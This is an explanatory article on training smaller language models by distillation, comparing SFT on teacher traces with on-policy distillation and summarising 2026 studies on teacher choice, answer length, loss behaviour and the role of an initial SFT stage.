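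When a run became unstable or a better base model was ready, the team collected the model's own traces from the earlier reinforcement learning and used SFT to train a fresh copy on them. About a million traces were enough for the copy to match the model that generated them. Much larger sets brought diminishing returns and risked narrowing the model's answers so much that it could explore less afterwards. The gains from synthetic data flattened because the student had caught up with its teacher, while further reinforcement learning kept raising the score.

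### When the teacher's scores do not help

On-policy distillation depends heavily on the match between teacher and student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model with each of two teachers. When the teacher was the same model after reinforcement learning, the student closed more than 80% of the score gap between them. The student did not improve with DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model as its teacher, although that model scored slightly higher than the first teacher.

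When Li and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter teacher on the student that had already been through reinforcement learning, the student's performance fell back to about where it had started. They conclude that teacher and student need similar ways of reasoning, and that the teacher must also have abilities the student's own training did not cover. Both DeepSeek models were trained on the same R1 traces, so the larger one apparently had little to add.

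Other work also suggests that a teacher's test score is a poor guide to its value here, as it was for imitation. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the highest-scoring teacher was the least effective for a small base model. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a teacher with extra reinforcement learning helped even on problems it could not solve, while a teacher trained with the same recipe as the student didn't help even on problems it always solved.

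Long answers are also difficult because a student's flawed reasoning is unfamiliar to the teacher too. Li and colleagues cut off long student answers and let the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens, the teacher's accuracy was 37 points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 it was only 2 points higher. Training worked best with length limits of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens and became unstable at 10,000 and above. This seriously limits the method on AIME, where good answers are often longer.

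The loss can also be very low when the answers are useless. According to *Mismatch Matters* (2026), when a student model repeats itself, the teacher can assign high probability to more repetition, and the measured disagreement between them falls almost to zero. Thinking Machines, by contrast, calls the loss "unhackable" because, in its view, a low value means the teacher would probably have written much the same thing.

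Training a student model only on problems it fails can lower its accuracy. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student this way with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, and accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted. The same software raised a weaker student's GSM8K score from 43.6% to 48.2%. The researchers suspect that the teacher, when given an answer that has already gone wrong, reinforces the error instead of correcting it.

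Their evidence is suggestive at best. Most of the comparisons used the 30 problems of AIME 2024, on which the untrained student's score ranged from 40.0% to 46.7%. The teacher also came from the same model series, so by Li and colleagues' account the student may have had little to learn from it on any problems. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) even found that a teacher's feedback pointed in a more useful direction on wrong answers than on right ones.

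### Does it matter who writes the answers?

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) provide the best evidence against the compounding-error explanation in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* They trained 1-billion-parameter student models on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, and separately varied the learning rate, whether the student or the teacher wrote the answers, and whether training used forward or reverse KL divergence. The best average accuracy was 72% with student-written answers and 73% with teacher-written ones. Across all settings, accuracy ranged from 71% to 73% with forward KL and from 35% to 72% with reverse KL.

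In both cases, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which ordinary SFT data doesn't contain. Some of on-policy distillation's advantage over SFT may therefore come from this richer feedback rather than practice on the student's own mistakes. Student-written answers did help on harder versions of the arithmetic task, but that advantage often disappeared after reinforcement learning.

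### Imitation is still the usual first stage

Even the successful runs mostly started from SFT. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small base model on 200,000 teacher responses before on-policy distillation, and throughout training it outperformed a student that had skipped this stage. The benefit of a larger SFT stage can also last through reinforcement learning. In AgentMath, the student trained on 300,000 traces led the one trained on 20,000 by 18 points on AIME 2024 before reinforcement learning and by 14 points after it, although the two runs may have differed in length.

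In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert describes SFT on about a million prompts as the start of a long process in which reinforcement learning supplies a growing share of the final performance. A developer whose scores have stopped rising at that point can test whether the model is the limit by briefly training it with reinforcement learning on problems it solves only sometimes. If the score rises, the model still had room to improve.
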